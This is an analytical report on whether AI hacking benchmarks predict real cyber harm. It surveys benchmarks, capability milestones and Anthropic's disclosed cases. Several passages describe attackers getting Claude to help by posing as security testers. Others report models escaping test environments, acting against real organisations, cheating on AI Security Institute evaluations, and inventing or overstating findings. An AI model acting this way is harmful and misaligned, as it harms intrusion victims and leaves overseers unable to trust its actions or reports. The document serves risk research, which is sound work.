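# Cyber misuse as a test of whether AI capability benchmarks track real-world harm

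## What is being tested, and why in cybersecurity

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Some cover ordinary work such as programming, and others cover abilities that a criminal or terrorist could use, such as breaking into a computer network or finding the error in a failed virology experiment. Companies, governments and forecasters often read a high score on the second kind as a sign that misuse is near. They are then using the score as a proxy, a measurable substitute for the outcome they care about, which is harm.

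People rely on proxies most heavily in biology. Forecasters and policymakers want questions about AI-enabled biological attacks that can be settled by a fixed date, but such attacks are so rare that almost any question about them would resolve "no", whatever AI's effect on the risk. So they ask instead about capability milestones, which can be reached without an attack. A milestone is a dated event in which a model first reaches a stated score or completes a stated task. *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, depended on whether OpenAI would give one of its systems a "High" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk before the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 forecasters were asked nearly the same question. Their median probability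 was 30%, and the answer turned out to be yes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* estimates how much a capability milestone would raise the risk of an attack. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most did not expect that to happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. By their own estimates, these experts should have raised their forecast fivefold because of that one test result. Checking whether five is the right multiplier would take decades of watching for epidemics.

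Safety policy relies on the same inference. Many AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies would ideally limit the risk itself, for instance the added likelihood that cybercriminals do a given amount of damage with a model. But risk estimates are still highly unreliable, and capabilities are easier to evaluate. The paper therefore recommends that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then decide mainly by the thresholds. This approach works only to the extent that capability, as measured, predicts harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI defines "High" biological capability as giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have,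 in creating known biological threats, but the paper's four "proxy evaluations" test a model's answers on protocols, tacit knowledge and planning.

Waiting for better evidence also has risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and acting late can leave society exposed. In 2025, several companies acted early by adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

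### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers call this kind of substitute a surrogate endpoint, and they have long experience of such substitutions going wrong. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome a clinical trial is about, such as blood pressure in place of deaths from heart disease. When the true outcome is rare or takes a long time to appear, using a more frequent or earlier one lets researchers run a smaller or shorter trial.

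Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set a strict condition for calling a measure a surrogate for the true outcome. Once a researcher knows how the surrogate has behaved in a patient, learning which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome. A treatment breaks the first condition if it affects survival in a way the surrogate doesn't capture. Prentice gives the example of a cancer therapy that acts on the tumour but has life-threatening toxic effects. He adds that whether a surrogate is suitable depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be suitable for comparing drugs against hypertension, but is unlikely to be suitable for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

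The best-known failure came from cardiology. Extra heartbeats arising in the ventricles after a heart attack are a risk factor for sudden death, so it was plausible that drugs already known to suppress them would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this, and its *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the result for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The investigators recruited 2,309 patients and randomised only the 1,727 whose arrhythmia a study drug had first suppressed, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone they compared. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking the two drugs died, against 22 of 725 taking placebo. The death rate was two and a half times as high on the drugs, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial.

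For AI misuse, the new model corresponds to the treatment, the benchmark score to the surrogate, and real attacks to the deaths. Prentice's condition would then require two models with the same score to produce the same amount of misuse, however much they differed in price, availability or safeguards. No benchmark is likely to meet this condition, but it is still useful because it draws attention to the ways a model can raise or lower harm without changing its score.

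### Order, proportion and mediation

The claim that benchmarks track harm can mean three things, each requiring different evidence. It may mean that milestones come before misuse (order), that higher scores go with more or worse misuse (proportion), or that the ability being tested makes the harm possible (mediation).

Lead time measures order. It is the time from a capability milestone to the first matching real incident, and it is negative if the incident came first. Mostly positive lead times would support order, provided that someone fixed the rules for matching milestones to incidents before looking at the dates. A run of negative lead times would refute it, since attackers would then be doing things with AI that no model had yet managed in testing. Positive lead times are easy to find, though, because any milestone from 2024 precedes every incident of 2026, related or not. A forecaster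 also needs lead times stable enough to estimate a rough date for the first incident after a new milestone.

Proportion gains support if misuse grows more after large jumps in score than after small ones, or if stronger models turn up in worse incidents than weaker models that attackers could get just as easily. It loses support if scores climb steeply while misuse stays flat. Both patterns are hard to interpret because noise in either measurement weakens the observed correlation. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) analyses this problem for a software company deciding whether to trust test scores and skip an experiment on live users. The observed squared correlation tends towards the true one multiplied by two fractions, each giving the share of a measurement's variation that is real and not noise. In the paper's worked example, the true squared correlation is 0.6 and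 the fractions are 0.8 and 0.5, so the analyst sees 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Counts of cyber incidents are probably noisier than a company's user experiments, so a weak correlation in the cyber record would not show that scores and misuse are unrelated.

Schultzberg also points out that a company that starts acting on test scores alone stops collecting the outcomes that could prove the scores wrong. Capability thresholds create a version of this problem. When a company withholds a model or adds safeguards because the model scored high, it prevents some of the misuse that the score predicted, so little misuse in the following year is weak evidence against the benchmark.

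Mediation is a causal claim that depends on uplift, the difference AI makes to what an actor can do. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site set 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks for eight weeks. Among those with only the internet, 6.6% completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecast for the AI group had been 27%. Biology test scores had been a poor guide to what novices could do in the lab with the same models.

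Nobody can randomise real hackers this way, so evidence for mediation in cybersecurity has to come from the details of incidents. An incident would support the claim if AI carried out the step that a benchmark measures for an attacker who could not have managed it alone. A fall in attacks of that kind after a company blocked the ability would also support it, provided the attackers had not switched to another tool. The claim is weaker if attackers get in by means that the benchmark leaves out, such as stolen passwords, or if skilled groups use AI only to save time on work they already did.

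Mediation and proportion need separate evidence. Schultzberg proves that two closely related properties are logically independent. Prentice's condition can hold within every intervention even when changes in the surrogate don't predict changes in the outcome from one intervention to the next. Proportion can also hold without mediation. Hacking scores might rise with misuse because better models are better at everything, including the writing and background research that attackers may actually want from them. A forecaster could still use the scores for as long as that pattern held, but they wouldn't help a company decide which ability to block, because blocking hacking would do little to reduce misuse.

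### From capability to damage

Several steps separate a test score from a loss, and misuse can stall at any of them. This report follows five stages: capability, access, adoption, completed intrusion and damage.

Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up well. Cybersecurity tests usually evaluate an AI agent, a model that runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. The agent's scaffold is the code and tools around the model that let it act, remember and chain steps together. A good scaffold can make a system more capable than the model alone, as the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes for biology. A benchmark result therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) observe that an attacker might build a different scaffold from the testers', possibly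 a better one.

Access means who can use the model and under what supervision. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring.

Attackers choose whether to use AI, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect them to do so where it cuts their costs, lets them hit many targets at once, requires little skill or helps them get past defences. An established criminal group whose methods already make money may have little reason to change them.

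A completed intrusion is an attack that gained access to its target. It is AI-assisted if a person used AI for part of the work, such as writing code, and AI-executed if AI itself carried out steps against the target, with or without close supervision. Damage means the financial losses, stolen data or interrupted services that result, and an intrusion can cause little of it.

Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords or money, is a case where AI models gained a relevant skill without a clear rise in recorded harm. Language models could write fluent phishing emails early on, and ChatGPT made one available to the public in November 2022. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no sign of a surge in the figures then available. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing from 2022 to 2023. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped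 sharply, which the group attributed to the closure of a free web domain service. If losing free domains hurts phishers more than AI-written emails help them, then writing was not what held them back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the possibility that researchers measured the wrong skill. On one theory, scammers write implausible messages on purpose because only the most gullible people answer them, in which case a test of how convincing an email sounds would miss what scammers want. Slow adoption could also explain the figures, and data that end in 2024 cannot rule it out.

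How much a capability matters also depends on who uses it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's existing resources to the rungs of a ladder, with the harmful outcome behind a gate higher up. AI supplies some of the missing rungs. A state agency may need only one more, while a novice using the same model may still lack most of them.

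### Why cybersecurity

Cybersecurity suits this check because both AI capability and real-world harm can be measured. Benchmarks provide dated scores for capability. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, forecasters predicted a year-end score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and a year later anyone could compare forecast and result to the percentage point. Harm can be measured because attacks are frequent enough to count. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask its panel about cybercrime losses in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* because the FBI publishes a yearly figure, which was nearly $21 billion for 2025.

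Forecasters can even ask about serious harm directly. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people estimated the chance of such an attack on critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The rules gave examples of disruption, such as a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million, and excluded pure espionage. By the end, the crowd put the chance at 4%, and the question resolved "no". However, credible reporting that called an attack "AI-enabled" was enough to meet the AI condition, so even in cybersecurity, part of the outcome can depend on how journalists and security firms describe an attack.

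Intrusions also leave records. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. According to CSIS, Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events within hours. Such records can show which steps AI took and in what order, the kind of detail needed to support a claim of mediation. AI companies also have records of their own users' conversations and commands. Anthropic drew on these in November 2025, when it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out most of an espionage campaign.

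CSIS attributes the speed of change in cybersecurity to operations taking place entirely online and to training that favours skills which are easy to check, such as coding. A benchmark can therefore resemble a real attack far more closely than a written biology test resembles laboratory work. If benchmarks track real-world harm in this convenient domain, that might owe a good deal to the resemblance, and would be little evidence by itself about domains without it. A failure would be more worrying for biology, because the benchmarks would have failed under favourable conditions.

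AI companies also see only part of the misuse. They can monitor the models they host, but not open-weight models that attackers run on their own machines. The victim of such an attack may discover the intrusion without learning whether AI was involved.

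## How hacking benchmarks work and when models passed them

Hacking benchmarks differ mainly in how much of a real attack they reproduce. They range from single self-contained puzzles to simulations in which a model has to find its own way through a company's network. Models progressed in roughly that order, with the best mastering most of the puzzles during 2025 and the networks in 2026.

Evaluators decide how long an agent may work, usually by capping its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and how many attempts count. Most report pass@1, a model's average success rate on a single attempt, which is the better guide to an attacker who gets only one chance. Others report pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, which is the better guide to an attacker who can fail repeatedly without consequences. Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1.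 If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which documents the scoring of about fifteen hacking tests, shows that OpenAI's scores allow 12 attempts on puzzles and 16 on networks.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a puzzle of the kind that security specialists solve in competitions. The model gets access to a small closed system with a weakness and succeeds if it recovers a hidden string. Scoring needs no judgement, since the string is either right or wrong. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. Another set, NYU CTF Bench, has about 200 tasks, all from past CSAW competitions (Siddik, 2026, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*). OpenAI tests its models on a subset of these.

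Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows Cybench scores rising from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, and the steep rise came in the second half of 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations, had essentially reached the maximum score, according to Epoch AI.

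Part of this rise could come from memorisation, because Cybench's tasks are taken from public competitions and models may have seen them in training. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, guards against this with private tasks written by its own experts. On the hardest of these, which involve steps such as chaining several flaws, the best models scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Scores on the private tasks and on Cybench jumped at about the same time, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the rise. Better scaffolds may explain some of it, because Irregular tested successive models with different scaffolds.

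The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced models, sorts its CTF tasks into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In December 2025, AISI reported that success on apprentice-level tasks had risen from roughly 10% to 50% over two years (cited in Siddik). By April 2026, the best models had success rates above 50% on its hardest tasks. Digital Today gives average success rates of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes on one task that AISI estimated could take a human expert about 12 hours.

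Unlike a real attacker, a CTF player is given a target and knows it has a weakness that someone has already found a way to exploit. CTF tasks also have no defenders, so a model can try a hundred wrong approaches with no consequence except the tokens it uses.

### Exploiting real flaws

Exploitation benchmarks use flaws from real software instead of invented puzzles. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised. Most of these benchmarks test only the ability to build the exploit, because the evaluator tells the model about the flaw. Four of the most widely used work as follows.

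| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known flaws | Any one of eight outcomes, such as access to protected files |
| CyberGym | Descriptions of 1,507 past flaws | A crash that does not also occur in the repaired version |
| ExploitGym | Descriptions of 898 flaws in the V8 browser engine, the Linux kernel and other programs | Running code of the model's choice, with standard protections off |
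| ExploitBench | Descriptions of 41 flaws in V8 | Up to 16 points for progress towards running such code, with standard protections on |

The first three benchmarks score each flaw as pass or fail, while ExploitBench gives partial credit. OpenAI uses 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 applications and makes the test harder by withholding the source code and the description of the flaw. BountyBench, from 2025, uses flaws for which companies had paid rewards, so evaluators can also express a model's successes in dollars. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench similarly counts the simulated money a model steals. It covers 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and the model has to find each flaw as well as exploit it. Mythos Preview exploited every contract it attempted.

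A score on one of these benchmarks is hard to interpret unless you know the highest possible score. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws can be fully exploited. According to Siddik, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Mythos Preview's total is 17% of all the flaws, or 27% of the exploitable ones if 65% can be exploited. ExploitBench includes only flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, so it has no such ceiling. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it in September 2026, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

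The tests also differ in how close they come to a usable attack. On CyberGym a model only has to crash a program, which often falls far short of controlling it. Even on ExploitBench, success means taking over part of one program, while an intruder usually must then reach other machines and avoid notice throughout.

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests finding and exploiting vulnerabilities together. The model gets current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal that evaluators can verify it has reached. Nobody has planted a flaw, and depending on the task, the model may have to discover a new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither solved any in the top difficulty group, "Elite". The difficulty labels are only predictions and not very accurate, since GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the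 "Hard" challenges but 30% of the "Medium" ones.

During this test, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system and an up-to-date mobile device. This result requires little extrapolation to real attacks, because a criminal who found the database flaw first could have used it against real servers. The model's attack on a common browser was less complete, because Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections.

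### Scenario tests and cyber ranges

Scenario tests and cyber ranges measure whether a model can combine such skills into an attack. To create *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular's staff break real incidents down into attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. They build new environments around these trees. Some environments contain simulated employees who may fall for a deception, and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to prevent models from training on them, so outsiders cannot check how realistic they are.

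The main score is the share of runs in which the model completes the whole scenario. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, and its successor Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 36.7%, according to Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra then reached 59% and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. With only ten scenarios, completing one more consistently can raise the score by ten percentage points.

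Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra a set of shorter private tasks in three categories. The model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. Most hacking tests omit the third category, evasion, which is the skill of avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on it, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

A cyber range is a simulated network that the agent has to compromise through many linked steps. AISI's The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network in which AISI planted a 32-step attack route. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its score is therefore 69% if measured by average steps and 30% if measured by completed attacks. The step average is better for tracking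 gradual progress, but an attacker who gets stuck at step 22 may gain nothing.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the range later that month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the network had no active defences, so the models faced no penalty for noisy behaviour. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

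AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. This time AISI planted no route and told each agent only to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the counts at 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

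Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that automated protection ran on the machines but no human or AI responded to incidents. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) explains that the agents had no login credentials but in effect began with a foothold in the network.

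Other conditions made it harder. The agents had no internet access, and the network had no employees to deceive and few of the neglected old systems that real intruders exploit. Zero Energy is strong evidence that these models can devise and carry out a new attack inside a well-built network with no active defenders. It is weaker evidence that they could get in from outside, and it doesn't test whether they could stay hidden.

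OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems or devise and execute new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI had already given both Astra models this rating, and AISI said its results supported the rating.

### Task length in human hours

Evaluators can also measure progress by the length of the tasks that models complete. They estimate how long a human expert would need for each task in a set, then fit a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An 80% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

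Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. These rates imply growth of about 2.8 and 5.9 times a year, respectively. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

A time horizon in hours is easier to interpret than a percentage on an unfamiliar test, and evaluators can keep adding longer tasks. But the horizon depends on which tasks they choose, and AISI calls its cyber tasks narrow. Even long tasks, when isolated, leave out defenders and the choice of target. The horizon also depends on the token limit. For its February estimate, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many.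 In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising such limits changes both the measured capability of agents and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

### Milestones from 2024 to December 2026

The table lists the main capability milestones in chronological order. Where a result has no date of its own, the table uses the model's release month.

| Date | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Cybench | 10% | Irregular |
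| Mid-2025 | Irregular's hard private tasks | Near zero | Irregular |
| Late autumn 2025 | Irregular's hard private tasks | About 60% | Irregular |
| November 2025 | Cybench | 82% | Irregular |
| December 2025 | AISI apprentice-level tasks | About 50%, up from about 10% over two years | Siddik |
| April 2026 | Cybench and CyberGym | Mythos Preview close to the maximum on both | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | First completion, by Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |
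| April 2026 | AISI's hardest CTF tasks | GPT-5.5 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% | Digital Today |
| By June 2026 | Cooling Tower | First completion, by a later version of Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | CyScenarioBench | Mythos 5 36.7% | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra 100% | Gooding |
| September 2026 | CyScenarioBench | GPT-6 Astra 59% | Irregular |
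| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 | Constantin |

These dates show only roughly when models gained each ability, which matters when comparing them with the dates of real incidents. A model can't pass a test that hasn't been built yet. GPT-6 Astra had been out since September when AISI published the model's success on Zero Energy in December, so the December date probably reflects when the range was ready more than when the ability appeared. Publication can also add a delay. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, and published the result about three weeks later.

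AISI published two results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones: 3 of 10 for an early version and 6 of 10 for a later version with the same name. Epoch AI found that the shared name had confused public debate, because some people were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version.

Open-weight models reach each milestone later than closed models, and that later date may matter more to attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

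### Combining tests into one scale

No single test covers the whole period, and companies rarely run all of them on the same model. Epoch AI therefore combines about fifteen into a cyber version of its Epoch Capabilities Index. The underlying method gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is then

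score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models with scores on several tests link those tests. If one model was tested on Cybench and ExploitGym, and another on ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, their ExploitGym scores make it possible to compare the two models and place all three tests on one scale.

The curve is S-shaped, so a percentage point reflects a larger gain in capability near the ends than in the middle. With a slope of 1, a rise from 95% to 98% represents the same gain as a rise from 50% to 72%. Near the top of the scale, a few faulty tasks could therefore hide a large improvement or create a false one. Epoch AI corrects for this by treating 95% as the maximum achievable score on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym.

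Epoch AI found in June 2026 that, by this measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the tests that left the most room for higher scores. GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken Mythos Preview, scoring twice as high on CyScenarioBench.

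Most of the index's components measure exploit-building, only one is explicitly about defence, and none tests evasion alone, so the index has the same gaps. Siddik declines to combine cyber measures, arguing that their tasks, scaffolds and definitions of success differ too much, and warns against reading them as estimates of real-world risk. Refusing to combine them seems too cautious for ranking models, since models that do well on one hacking test tend to do well on others. But the warning about risk is right, because a one-point rise on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed change in attacks or losses. Researchers who want to convert index scores into either need a separate model.

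### Saturation and the search for harder tests

A benchmark is saturated once most new models score near its maximum. It can still identify weak models, but it no longer distinguishes between strong ones. The maximum may be well below 100%, because some tasks contain errors that make them impossible. Saturation was one reason GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked so similar in spring 2026, because many of the tests people used to compare them left little room for higher scores. Saturation also limits any study of whether higher scores go with more misuse. Cybench scores can barely rise further, so they would stay almost flat even if AI-assisted attacks doubled.

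Models have passed new tests quickly. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed ExploitBench among the new benchmarks that could still separate the best models, and three months later GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on it. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company had written off the public cyber benchmarks as "useless" by the end of 2025. Its agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks, with help from extra training and human experts.

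Evaluators responded in 2026 partly by making the tasks more open-ended, as Irregular did with real products in FrontierCyber and AISI did with its unplanted network. They also began to look more closely at cost and time, which can distinguish models that succeed equally often. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the median cost fell from $429 to $168. For an attacker with many targets, the lower cost could matter as much as a higher success rate. AISI plans to run the next version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, which should show how much the configuration mistake helped.

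The consultancy Booz Allen scores its Cyber Weapon Index from network traffic, machine logs and intrusion-detection records in a live environment, not from the model's own account of its actions. These records could also show how visible an attack was, which a count of successes leaves out. According to Axios, the US government gave its agencies until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking advanced models. Secret tests are harder for developers to train on, but the public may never learn when models pass them.

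More capable agents also make the results harder to trust. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent finds the answer without doing the intended task, the success rate overstates the skill the evaluator meant to measure. Evaluators have to read long records of what the agent did to check for this, and AISI has since released a tool, Transect, to help.

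An agent that can attack a realistic test network may also be able to leave it. Siddik describes a CTF environment, run by a third party for Anthropic, that had live internet access even though the instructions described it as an offline simulation. Models in it reached the systems of real organisations. That summer, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. By October it had tightened the security of its test environments.

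## The AI-assisted intrusions reported in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all detailed accounts of AI-assisted intrusions come from companies, and each company sees only part of an attack. An AI developer has the attacker's exchanges with its model but may never learn whether a victim paid. A security firm sees the damage on the victim's machines but often can't tell which commands a model chose. Public accounts rarely combine the two kinds of record, so most cases are well documented from only one side.

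Anthropic disclosed two cases from 2025 that shaped the debate. In both, the attackers used Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on the company's Claude models and can write code and run commands. Anthropic labels each group it tracks "GTG", for "Generative Threat Group", followed by a number.

### GTG-2002, the extortion operation

In this operation a criminal stole data and threatened to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), from late August, says the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen material included patient records, bank details and export-controlled documents.

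Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, helped the criminal break into networks, collected passwords and disguised malicious programs so that antivirus software would miss them. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted their financial figures. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin but were occasionally higher. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

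The criminal's contribution is harder to determine. They gave Claude a file of standing instructions with detailed attack methods, priorities for choosing targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. Someone who can write such a file is probably not a novice. Anthropic calls the file only a guide to preferences, and attributes both tactical and strategic decisions to Claude. Jacob Klein, who heads the company's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. When Anthropic disclosed its next big case in November, it described the new case more dramatically and the summer's operation less so. It said that humans had been "very much in the loop" in the summer, and that the attacker had started from remote-access connections that were already compromised.

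Outsiders can't verify the account in the August report, because its sample instructions and ransom notes are simulations and it names no victims. The report is good evidence that a criminal used Claude on live networks, since Anthropic has the records of that use, but it is weaker evidence that Claude increased what the criminal could do. Klein thought one person could now do what would once have taken a team. That is plausible, but nobody knows what this person could have done without Claude.

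Even the date of the thefts is uncertain. Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot* places them in July 2025, while Anthropic's November report says the company identified the activity in June.

### GTG-1002, the espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the second operation in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it and published its findings on 13 November. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It says the group gained access to high-value targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and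 apparently passed some of that access to other teams for longer-term spying.

The operators had built a scaffold around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the scaffold divided the attack into small tasks and distributed them among several instances of Claude. The instances mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value. To get Claude to cooperate, the operators posed as employees of security companies doing defensive tests.

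People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, a figure quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

Anthropic's claim that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work drew the most attention. Anthropic inferred the figure from the volume, speed and pattern of requests, and did not define the unit of work. The figure can't be a share of time in the report's two worked examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, and a person took five to twenty minutes. If the shortest human times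 went with the shortest Claude times, and the longest with the longest, people accounted for about 3–5% of the total time. Their share of the commands would be smaller still, because Claude made several requests per second at its busiest. People made a much larger share of the decisions that mattered, because they chose every target and decided when to attack.

Anthropic also treats the speed as proof that the model was working autonomously. The speed rules out a person typing each instruction, but it doesn't show how much Claude was deciding, because part of the autonomy came from conventional software in the operators' scaffold, which tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

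According to the report, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic says this is still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

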